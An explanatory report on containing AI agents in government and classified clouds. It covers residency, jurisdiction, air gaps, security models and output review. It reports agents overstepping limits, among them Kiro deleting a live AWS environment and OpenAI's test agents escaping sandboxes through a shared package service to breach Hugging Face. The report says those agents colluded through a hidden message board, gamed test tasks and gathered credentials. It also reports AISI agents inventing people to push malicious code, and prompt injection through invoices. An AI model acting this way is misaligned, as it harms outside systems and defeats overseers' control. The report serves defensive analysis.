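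Residency has even less effect on an agent that changes things without moving much data. Suppose an agent runs on a server in AWS's Frankfurt region and has a credential that allows it to delete databases in any region of the commercial partition. It sends the database service in Virginia a deletion request containing little more than a command and the name of a database. Both regions use the same identity system, so the service accepts the credential and deletes the database. AWS has still kept its residency promise, because all the German data is still in Frankfurt.

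A narrower permission, a block on network traffic to Virginia or a separate partition would have prevented the deletion, but a promise about where data is stored would not have.

Some commercial agents are designed to work across regions, such as Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps customers manage their cloud services. Microsoft says that all data goes to the agent's own region, wherever the services it manages are located. If a customer set up the agent in the United States to manage a service in Frankfurt, the agent's prompts and its analysis of that service would go to the United States. Moving the agent to Europe would prevent this but would not reduce its power over services elsewhere.

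Residency still has some value for containment. If a customer forbids global routing, fewer systems handle its prompts and there are fewer places to search after a leak. This helps limit accidental spread by the provider, but it doesn't stop an agent from sending data out through the customer's own email.

### The CLOUD Act and the French Senate

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if they store it abroad. Investigators still need a warrant or another valid legal order. Congress passed the law while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails stored in Ireland. InfoQ points out that the Act applies to Anthropic as a US company, so moving Claude's processing to Europe will not exempt the data from the Act.

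On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US authorities without the French authorities' agreement. He said that he could not, but that it had never happened and that Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded.

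Critics of American clouds often cite this answer, although it did not reveal that any data had been disclosed or that any new legal power existed. Any provider subject to the Act would have to say the same. The answer matters because a Microsoft executive gave it under oath, and because it shows that the EU Data Boundary, which Microsoft had completed four months earlier, does not settle the question of jurisdiction.

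Providers reply that such orders are rare and that encryption can make them ineffective. AWS said in 2025 that it had disclosed no business or government content stored outside the United States to the US government since it began reporting the figure in 2020. It also pointed out that the Act can apply to European providers that do business in the United States. AWS's record is good evidence that such orders seldom succeed, but the US government still has the legal power to issue them, and that power will matter more to a government planning for a serious dispute with Washington.

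Stanciuc reports that Microsoft now lets customers keep the master key to their data on hardware they own. A provider that holds only encrypted files and has no access to the key cannot hand over readable copies. This protects the supply office's contract better in storage than during inference, when the model needs readable text. The office could avoid sending the contract to Microsoft at all by running a model on its own hardware, an option Microsoft also offers.

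### The Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework

The European Commission published its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* in October 2025 to compare bids to supply EU institutions with cloud services, in a tender worth up to €180 million over six years. The framework divides sovereignty into eight objectives and grades a service on each from 0, for no sovereignty, to 4, for complete EU control with no critical dependence on outsiders. A bidder must reach a minimum grade on every objective. The Commission then calculates a weighted score, in which the supply chain counts for 20 percent, more than any other objective, and law and jurisdiction count for only 10 percent.

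The separate grades distinguish promises that marketing often combines. A cloud run by EU residents on American software, for example, could get a high grade for operations and a low one for technology. The weighted score can hide such differences, so a buyer with a particular concern should look at the separate grades.

Several objectives are relevant to containing an agent:

- **Operations and supply chain** concern who can maintain the service and where its components come from, and therefore who else might reach into it.
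- **Security** includes who controls monitoring and logs, which investigators need after an agent misbehaves.
- **Data and AI** covers the customer's control of encryption keys, its ability to audit the use of AI services, and whether processing stays in Europe. Audits can reveal what an agent did, while the location of processing mostly affects who else handles its prompts.

The objective on law and jurisdiction, like the CLOUD Act and Carniaux's testimony, mainly concerns who may compel a provider to give access. Neither a US court order nor immunity from US courts would change an agent's credentials. But an agent can increase the amount of data an order would produce if the provider keeps its prompts, memories and logs, because these may contain passages from documents that the customer stores elsewhere, encrypted under its own key. The supply office can reduce this exposure by keeping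 Copilot conversations for less time and turning off memory for officials who handle sensitive contracts.

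## Air-gapped and classified enclaves

A customer that does not want its prompts to leave can run the model in an air-gapped enclave, which has no ordinary connection to the internet. The enclave still needs a model, software updates and documents to work on, and people outside usually need the results. How well the enclave contains an agent therefore depends largely on which transfers its operators allow.

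### Models and documents on the way in

AWS introduced its Top Secret-East region in 2014 and describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. In 2017 it added a Secret region, which it offers to intelligence agencies, the Defense Department, civilian agencies and defence contractors. Although these regions are isolated, many organisations use them over classified government networks or private lines, and AWS operates the equipment.

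A customer that wants fewer outsiders involved can run a disconnected cloud itself, such as the air-gapped form of Google Distributed Cloud. The customer's administrators then install updates and keep the logs. The provider's staff no longer have a daily role, but the administrators usually know the software less well than they do.

Suppose a military supply office keeps its ammunition records in a Secret enclave and wants an AI agent to work with them there. An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters, and ordinary software that uses them to produce answers. Typically, the developer hands over a digitally signed copy. The receiving staff check the signature, scan the software for malicious code and test the model on a separate system. If they are satisfied, they copy it into the enclave and connect it to the records. Each new version has to go through the same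 steps.

The signature shows that the file is the one the developer sent, and the scan can find known kinds of malicious code. Neither shows how the model will behave, so the office has to rely on its tests for that.

Documents enter an enclave far more often than models do. Staff can carry them in on disks or send them over a one-way hardware link, often called a data diode, which has a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can return. The receiver cannot confirm that a file has arrived, so the sender usually adds redundant data to make up for losses. An inward diode protects against leaks better than a software rule because nobody can reverse it by changing a setting, but it does not affect what the incoming documents contain.

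Results leave the enclave by a separate route, a cross-domain transfer, which usually goes through a guard. A guard is a computer that connects two networks and releases only material that meets its rules, such as files of an approved type with no Secret markings. If the rules don't settle whether material can be released, a trained person reads it first.

### The Bell–LaPadula rules

The classic rules for such networks come from David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, who began developing a mathematical model of secrecy for the US Air Force in 1973. In their model, every program and every file has a level, rising from Unclassified to Secret to Top Secret. A program may read only files at or below its own level, and may write only to files at or above it.

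| An agent at the Secret level | Unclassified file | Secret file | Top Secret file |
|---|---|---|---|
| May read it | Yes | Yes | No |
| May write to it | No | Yes | Yes, although many systems forbid this too |

The ban on writing down is meant to stop programs from copying secrets into a lower-level file without their user's knowledge. If program P reads file A and then writes to file B, the bans on reading up and writing down require L(A) ≤ L(P) ≤ L(B), where L is the security level, so the information cannot end up at a lower level than it started. This holds for a chain of any number of programs, whatever they are trying to do, so the rules are well suited to an agent whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. However, they apply only to reads and writes that the system controls, so they do not close the covert channels that Lampson described.

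The rules protect secrecy but not integrity, meaning the accuracy and trustworthiness of data and software, because they let information move upwards freely. If a supplier's unclassified invoice contains hidden instructions, an agent at the Secret level may read the invoice, follow the instructions and record a delivery of ammunition that never arrived. Both rules allow this, since the agent has only read down and written at its own level. A faulty software update can come in the same way.

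Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, published a matching model for integrity in 1977. He reversed the two rules, so that a program may not read less trustworthy data or write to data more trustworthy than itself. Under the strict version, the agent could not read the invoice. Under a milder version, it could read the invoice but would drop to the invoice's level of trust and lose its permission to change the stock records. This would stop the false entry, but an agent that reads outside documents all day would soon be unable to change anything important.

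Bell and LaPadula had to exempt certain trusted programs from the ban on writing down, because a Secret network that could never release anything would be of little use to people outside it. A guard is such a program, and the mathematical guarantee does not cover what it releases.

### Infections of isolated networks

In 2008, malicious code spread through classified and unclassified systems of US Central Command. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, disclosed in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which somebody inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The rule for removable media failed as a boundary because staff could use the same kind of drive on networks of different sensitivity. Lynn called it the most significant breach of US military computers to that point. He described the code as poised to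 deliver plans to an adversary, but did not write that it had delivered any. The Defense Department banned removable drives in November 2008 and partly lifted the ban in early 2010, presumably because people needed to move files.

Attackers were still using removable drives to reach isolated computers many years later. ESET, a Slovak security company, reported in October 2024 that a group it calls GoldenJackal had attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019, and at a government organisation in the European Union between May 2022 and March 2024. The group wanted confidential files, and it used the drives that staff carried between connected and isolated computers to get malware in and files out. ESET did not attribute the attacks to a particular country. It also did not name the victims, so what they fixed afterwards is not public.

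An intruder can do harm without getting any information out. Stuxnet, a program that researchers discovered in 2010, entered Iran's isolated uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on removable drives, and interfered with its equipment. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The Bell–LaPadula rules do not address integrity failures like this one.

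A 2021 ESET survey suggests that these cases are typical. The company examined 17 sets of malicious tools that attackers had built for isolated networks over 15 years, and all 17 relied on USB drives. It found no real attack that used signals such as sound or radio to cross an air gap, although researchers have often demonstrated such methods. The survey may have missed subtler methods, because a security company mostly sees what its own products can detect, but attackers had little need for them while staff were carrying drives across the gap every week.

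The usual defences against infected drives protect agents less well. Scanners check for malicious software, but a prompt injection can be an ordinary sentence in a document. A supply office that bans all flash drives and scans every incoming file could still let in an invoice that misleads its agent.

### Reviewing what leaves

Human review before release is practical while people write the documents, but agents can produce more than reviewers can check. Suppose an enclave has 500 agents and each produces 40 outputs a day for release. At two minutes per output, reviewing all 20,000 would take about 667 hours, or 84 eight-hour shifts, every day. GenAI.mil has far more agents than this example, with 100,000 or more.

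If software clears 95 percent of the 20,000 daily outputs, people have to read only the remaining 1,000, which takes about 33 hours, and five shifts are enough. But the other 19,000 would leave the enclave each day without anyone reading them, so their safety would depend on the software.

Suppose the software wrongly clears one in every thousand of those 19,000, or 19 a day. Five shifts provide 40 hours, so the reviewers have nearly seven hours left for spot checks, enough for about 200 of the 19,000. If they recognise every mistake they see, they would find one every five days on average, by which time about 95 would have gone out. An agent with its own goal would be harder to catch, because it could learn what the software accepts and write accordingly.

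| | People read everything | Software clears 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that people must read each day | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer-hours | About 667 | About 33 |
| Eight-hour shifts | 84 | 5 |
| Outputs released on the software's word alone | 0 | 19,000, less any spot checks |

A guard also depends on correct labels. If someone has marked a Secret fact as unclassified, a guard that follows its rules perfectly will release it. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in October that the Defense Department would test an AI system for classifying information within six months. The pilot covers classification decisions, not release between networks, but it responds to the same shortage of human attention. Hundreds of officials now make these decisions with outdated tools, and the department has a backlog of about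 140 million paper pages.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could correct many human errors, including the common habit of classifying too much. He also warned that the software might misclassify information faster than people do, and that an adversary could infer a secret from several individually harmless pieces of information. A reviewer with two minutes per output can hardly notice that it completes a pattern begun in last week's reports.

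The supply office can reduce the load more safely by releasing less, much as it did with the reviewed form between its two agents. If its commanders need only a daily count of each kind of ammunition, the agents can keep their reports inside the enclave and send out a short table of numbers.

### Agreements and running systems

On 1 May 2026, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, AWS, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up backed by NVIDIA. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some were already on contract while others were still settling the details. The department did not say when the models would be available. Breaking Defense described all eight companies' AI as approved for the networks, but DefenseScoop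 found it unclear whether every company had full authorisation or some were still working towards it. DefenseScoop's more cautious reading fits better with the unfinished contracts.

In an interview quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the department's AI office, said the department also wanted to extend GenAI.mil to both levels. He expected more models on the platform within a few months.

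Some models were running on classified networks by September. Until this year, Anthropic's Claude was the main one. It ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the military uses for intelligence and command. After a dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department began replacing Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, as saying that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that Maven had switched months earlier. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok, from SpaceX's AI business, much faster.

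At the same conference, another official still described frontier models on the Secret and Top Secret networks as a future step. Both statements can be true if Maven's users already had the models and the wider workforce did not. Neither official said how many agents there were, and a model that answers questions inside Maven may not act through software tools.

In June, AWS opened its classified cloud to more companies through AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, which lets approved contractors and research institutions run their own classified work, up to Secret, in the Secret-East region. Amazon reports that the service has a provisional authorisation at Level 6 and that customers connect from their existing secure facilities over private, dedicated lines. Contractors previously had to build and maintain classified systems on their own premises, which could take months. Dave Levy of AWS says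 they can now set up a new environment in days (Washington Technology, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*, 2026). Northrop Grumman was the first to move work there.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which maintains American nuclear weapons, announced its own cloud environment with AWS on 30 June. The environment is for Secret information and Restricted Data, a legal category that covers nuclear weapon design.

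| Arrangement | Agreed or announced | Known to be running |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and SpaceX | AI on Level 6 and 7 networks | ChatGPT and Grok in Maven, according to Michael |
| Google, Microsoft, AWS, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection | The same | Not confirmed in the reports from May or September |
| AWS Secret Cloud for Industry | Contractors' own work up to Secret, with generative AI available | Northrop Grumman's first workloads; Amazon does not mention any agents |
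| NNSA's cloud with AWS | An environment for Secret information and Restricted Data | The environment itself |

With the industry service, a single failure could affect more than one contractor. When each contractor had its own classified computer room, a runaway agent in one had no direct connection to the others. In Secret-East, contractors share AWS infrastructure. They presumably share an identity system too, because AWS has one for each partition. AWS probably runs secure systems better than most contractors do, but a flaw such as a missing tenant check could now expose several companies' secrets at once.

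### Developer influence over a deployed model

The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic raised the question of whether a company can control its model inside a classified network. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission for every lawful use, and Anthropic refused. In early March 2026 the department formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems.

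The department argued that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" and could affect its models before and after delivery. Anthropic replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it could influence a model only before deployment. Afterwards it had "no back door or remote kill switch" and could not see how the department used the model. The model did not change by itself, and Anthropic could not send it undisclosed updates. Its engineers could work on a deployed model only if the department gave them access and supervised them. The government also tested each model before deploying it.

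This was one party's account, but the government later conceded the main point, acknowledging during the court case that Anthropic had no hidden access. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) describes this concession and a late August ruling in which Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found the designation unlawful under one statute. Lin wrote that the company "undisputedly lacks any such access" and that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

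On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

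The two rulings differ on the law but are consistent about access. Katsas's sentence concerns the model's design, which a developer settles before delivery. The judges had focused on design at the May hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as worrying that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". Lawfare reports that, in the California case, the government argued that Anthropic might build in undisclosed restrictions that could endanger troops and civilians. The appeals court held that such a fear was reasonable, but did not find that Anthropic had tampered with anything.

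Developers shape their models for government customers before delivery. Anthropic said in its brief that it had trained special versions of Claude to work with classified material that the standard versions might refuse to handle. The customer knew about this change and wanted it, but a developer could also train in a behaviour without the customer's knowledge. Testing might reveal it, though testers can try only a small share of the situations that will arise in use.

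An air gap therefore ends a developer's control over a model after delivery, but the effects of the developer's training remain. This also applies to the companies that replaced Anthropic, as Anthropic pointed out. Using several suppliers, as the department now does, makes it easier to compare models and to switch off a suspect one. It also means more files from more companies, and each file needs testing.

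An unchanging model can still behave differently from week to week because its answers depend on the documents it reads and the tools it can use, both of which the enclave's own staff supply.

### Slower patches and fewer observers

Isolation delays security fixes. Microsoft fixed the 2025 flaw in its public identity system worldwide within three days of Mollema's report. A disconnected enclave would have to wait for someone to bring in the new software and test it. If an enclave accepts updates once a month, a fix waits about 15 days on average before the transfer begins, and the flaw stays open to anyone already inside, including an agent, until the fix is installed. Operators can shorten the delay by testing less, but then a faulty or malicious update is more likely to get through.

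The developer also can no longer monitor the model. AI companies often run extra software alongside their commercial models, such as classifiers that flag dangerous requests and probes that measure a model's internal activity. Anthropic stated that it could not operate or access any of these once Claude was in the department's systems. This lack of access supports the company's defence in court, but it also leaves all the monitoring to the department. The department has more reason than anyone to do this well, but it cannot use what the developer learns from millions of other users unless somebody brings that knowledge in.

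Outside researchers have even less access to classified regions, which are much harder to enter than the national clouds that Mollema was already unable to test. The public also knows less than it did about who runs the military's AI programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported in November that the Pentagon would not confirm who was running the Maven programme. The department's AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, had removed all but two of its leaders from its website. Secrecy about military operations is normal, but Maven had a publicly named director as recently as August.

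## What agents have done with their access

Little is public about what AI agents do inside government partitions. The best evidence comes from AWS's engineering work, where an agent played a part in an outage, and from test environments, where agents reached external systems that were off limits. The agent at AWS used someone's existing permissions, as most agents do.

### How an agent gets its authority

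A military supply office that wants an agent to tidy up its old stock records can give it authority in three ways. The agent can have its own account, with a list of permitted actions written by an administrator. A staff member can delegate to it through a token that covers some of their own permissions. Or an administrator can start it on a computer where they are already signed in, which lets the agent do everything they can.

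A delegated agent may take only the actions that its user is permitted to take and has granted to the agent. An agent with an operator's full permissions may do anything the operator may do. An agent with its own account has separate permissions, which an administrator can limit to very few actions or carelessly make broader than the operator's.

Suppose an administrator may take 200 kinds of action and the tidying job needs five of them:

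| Source of authority | Actions open to the agent | Name in the cloud's log | Effect of cutting the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own account | 5, if the list matches the job | The agent's | Only the agent stops |
| Delegation | 30, if the administrator grants that many | The administrator's, often with the program's name | The administrator can usually keep working |
| An operator's full permissions | All 200 | The administrator's | The administrator may lose access too |

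Giving an agent its own account is usually the safest choice, but it creates a risk when many people share the agent. If the agent may read every unit's records and a clerk may read only one unit's, the clerk can get the rest by asking the agent. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, because the agent uses its authority for someone who lacks it. Staff can share a GenAI.mil agent with a whole team, so its builder has to consider what the least trusted team member could get from it.

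Full permissions are the quickest to arrange, because nobody has to list what the agent is allowed to do. They are also riskier to give to an agent than to a person. Organisations tend to give people more authority than they need on any one day, expecting them to hold back. An administrator who is allowed to delete the stock database knows that colleagues are using it and would ask someone first. An agent started from that administrator's computer has the same permission but doesn't know that the database is in use.

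### Valid requests with different motives

Suppose the stock agent deletes the storage area that holds last year's delivery records. It may have mistaken them for duplicates, or it may have followed instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice. Or it may have entered a false delivery some weeks ago and be removing the evidence, a goal nobody gave it.

The control plane receives the same request in all three cases: a valid token, the name of the storage area and a command to delete it. It carries out the command because the token's bearer is allowed to delete storage areas. It has no access to the invoice or the agent's written reasoning.

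The log will record that a known identity deleted a storage area at a certain time. To tell which of the three things happened, an investigator needs the agent's own records, including the documents it read, and the office may not have kept them. If the agent was using an administrator's full permissions, the log may not show that an agent was involved.

Hostile instructions can also arrive in the agent's software. McLaughlin reported in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that a hacker had found a way to upload malicious code to Amazon Q Developer, AWS's AI coding assistant. The code contained instructions to delete data from customers' computers. If the assistant had followed them, it would have been using permissions the customer had given it.

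### The Cost Explorer interruption

The outage that Breaking Defense mentioned in its article on the Pentagon's agents affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending. It happened in mid-December 2025 in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The exact day is not public; the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) uses 15 December as an approximation.

The Financial Times reported on 20 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the incident, that engineers had let Kiro, AWS's AI coding agent, change a customer-facing system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. The Decoder summarises the report in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. AWS treated such tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. AWS would normally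 have required a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it. One senior AWS employee called the outages involving AI tools "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejected this account the next day. It attributed what it called a brief interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that the misconfigured role could have led to the same problem with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. It also said that no other service was affected and that no customer had asked about the interruption. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds Amazon's explanation that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

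The two accounts differ mainly in what they call the cause. Amazon described it as "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", which concedes that one was, but did not say in its statement whether Kiro chose to delete anything. Amazon is right that permissions mattered, because a narrower role would have prevented the deletion whatever Kiro had decided. But excess permissions can exist for years without doing harm, and they become dangerous when somebody considers using them. Few engineers would delete a running service to change it, but if the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro treated that as a reasonable way to do the job.

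Amazon's remark about Kiro's default setting doesn't establish whether somebody had turned off the requests for authorisation or the engineer received one and approved it. In the first case, the agent had no supervision at that moment. In the second, the engineer, much like Microsoft's digital escorts, approved a command without foreseeing its effect. AWS's internal report on the event might settle the question, but TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never released it.

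Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and gave staff more training. A second reviewer would help in either case, provided the reviewer understands the change. The Decoder points out that adding these safeguards only afterwards fits poorly with the claim that user error alone was to blame.

The evidence for a second outage is thinner. Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times about an incident involving Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first replied that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's account of some outages in its retail business was also disputed. Fortune (2026) reported in March that an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that somebody removed the reference before a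 meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI and that that incident's cause was unrelated to AI.

AWS's Chinese regions form a separate partition. Public sources do not establish how Kiro, using the engineer's access, reached a service there. The engineer may have had a credential for the Chinese partition, or Kiro may have changed something in an internal system that AWS uses to manage several partitions. Kiro's *Supported regions* lists Northern Virginia, Frankfurt and the two GovCloud regions, and none in China. However, the list is for customers, so it is weak evidence of how Amazon's own engineers use the tool.

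If Kiro used a credential for the Chinese partition, its mistake could have damaged only that partition, but a similar mistake made through an internal management system might have reached several. In either case, Kiro would have used access that AWS had set up for its own staff, so the incident is not evidence that it broke through the separation between partitions.

### Kiro in GovCloud

AWS began offering Kiro to GovCloud customers on 16 February 2026, four days before the Financial Times published its story. AWS (2026) advertised that the agent can connect to databases, programming interfaces and "other enterprise resources" through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. On 25 June, AWS (2026) announced that Kiro was authorised at FedRAMP's High level (under the older labels) and at the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5.

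Claude Opus 4.8 became available in GovCloud in June, according to AWS (2026). AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 and NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super 120B now available on Kiro* (2026) announced two more models on 30 June and described GPT-5.4 as able to "operate software environments".

Government users of Kiro must sign in through a GovCloud identity system rather than a personal GitHub or Google account, and the models they use run in GovCloud. However, according to Kiro's *AWS GovCloud Support*, commercial and government customers install the same program, which sends traffic to the partition that matches the user's sign-in. Malicious code in that installer, like the code someone inserted into Q Developer, could therefore reach engineers in both partitions.

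None of this limits the role an engineer gives Kiro. A defence contractor that gave the agent an overly broad role in GovCloud would recreate the conditions of the December outage, though the damage would probably stay within GovCloud.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

Kiro had permission for what it reportedly did, but OpenAI's agents took unauthorized actions for weeks before the company understood what was happening.

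OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and did not give them internet access. They could install software packages through an internal service that many sandboxes shared, which fetched the packages from the internet. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated", but the agents got out through the shared service. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

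Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, citing OpenAI's technical report, reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, updated into September, describes the agents' activity as the most severe of its kind that the company has found from its models.

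The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had been using the shared service to exchange messages. Most already had the expected answers by the time they attacked Hugging Face. They wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found the answers, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

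At first the agents pursued their assigned goal by forbidden means. Later, some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group, which is much closer to pursuing a goal nobody gave them. Others recognised the activity as wrong and refused to take part. The refusals are encouraging, but the average behaviour of a large group of agents can mislead, because one agent that found a way out could leave it on the message board for the rest, even though several others had declined.

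#### Warnings and detection

OpenAI had several chances to notice before the breach:

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
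| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents put the shared service out of action | The security team removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service; tests resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken in | OpenAI had not yet connected this with its own tests |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials at OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigating |
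| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the breach | It notified Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement the next day |

The agents had been running code on Hugging Face's servers since 11 July, eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to them. At least two groups of staff had known about the message board before the July outage, but the people leading the response to the outage did not understand what it meant and treated the outage as an ordinary security problem. OpenAI finished rebuilding the service on 8 July, and the agents regained internet access the same day. OpenAI had left the rebuilt service connected to the same kind of agents, with the same nearly impossible tasks.

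The sandboxes' network isolation failed because of flaws in the one service that connected them to everything else. OpenAI reported the flaws to the service's vendor and cut off its staff's access to its main research model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards the company has since added, which include monitoring every internal use of models with tools.

#### Safeguards missing from the tests

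The test was meant to measure the most the models could do, so OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards. It used models adjusted to refuse fewer hacking requests and ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous activity in public products. It also left out the standing instructions and surrounding software that guide its models in ordinary use, and did not run its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

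OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring system it was using in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence that the agents' reasoning revealed what they were doing. However, OpenAI had improved the monitors with the incident in mind, so testing them on that incident will overstate how well they work. Alerts also help only if staff act on them, and staff let the test continue after an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

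OpenAI also built a new evaluation that measures how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it during the same kind of test. It found that the rate "can drop over 100x" with the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT, which do not change the model itself. The word "can" suggests that the drop was not always so large. OpenAI's summary does not give the rates before and after, so many attempts could remain if the initial rate was high.

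Most of this account comes from OpenAI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out the investigation, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That week excludes the missed warnings in May and June and the takeover of the research cluster on 19 July.

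### Tests by outside evaluators

On 4 August, while still investigating, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two further incidents at outside organisations that test its models. The two had quite different causes.

Irregular, a security testing company, ran exercises in which models had to find hidden information in a simulated network. It told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, so they needed no special skill to get out. In one exercise, the made-up name of the target happened to match a real website, and a model broke into the site, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation.

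The people who set up the test made this mistake, and it could happen in a partition too. Suppose the supply office tells its agent that it is working in a closed training copy of the stock system, but somebody has connected the agent to the real one. An agent that believes this has no reason to be careful. Telling an agent that its environment is isolated is a safeguard only if it is true, so somebody has to check the connections.

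*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs across seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools, and had the developers' classifiers turned off. In ten runs, models went beyond what AISI had sanctioned, taking 19 separate actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these actions came from one agent's sustained effort. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

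AISI stresses that no model escaped from its sandbox. The agents did not try to break the technical boundary around AISI's own systems, but they crossed an unwritten limit. AISI had intended them to attack only the simulated network but had not told them how they might use the internet. In some runs, a faulty task description also made the task appear impossible within the rules. AISI notes that this only partly explains the behaviour, because agents also exceeded the intended limit in runs where they had the necessary instructions.

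Ten runs in 122 is about 8 percent, but that rate should not be applied to ordinary use, because the conditions were permissive and the tasks called for hacking. The delay in detection is more informative. Nobody was watching the test itself, so the unsanctioned activity continued from 25 July until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving the network. Staff then stopped everything within about an hour.

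Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing.

### From test environments to government partitions

Test environments and government partitions both block most connections but keep a few shared services that nearly every program needs. An agent that cannot reach the internet can usually still reach those services.

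Package, update and identity services all have connections or powers that the programs using them lack. Flaws in such services have done damage before, as when the SolarWinds intruders got in through monitoring software with broad access. OpenAI's agents also obtained a signing key for the internal package service, which let them create administrator credentials for it. A stolen signing key made the larger Storm-0558 intrusion possible too, though the intruders in that case were human.

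The comparison is weaker in other respects:

| | OpenAI's test environment | Agents in a government partition |
|---|---|---|
| Shared services | An internal package service that many sandboxes used | Package, update and identity services that many customers or programs use |
| Accreditation | An internal research network under the company's own rules | FedRAMP and Impact Level reviews |
| Safeguards | Reduced, with no reasoning monitors on the test | Normally the provider's production settings |
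| Tasks | Finding and exploiting weaknesses, some perhaps impossible | Mostly office work, searches and programming |
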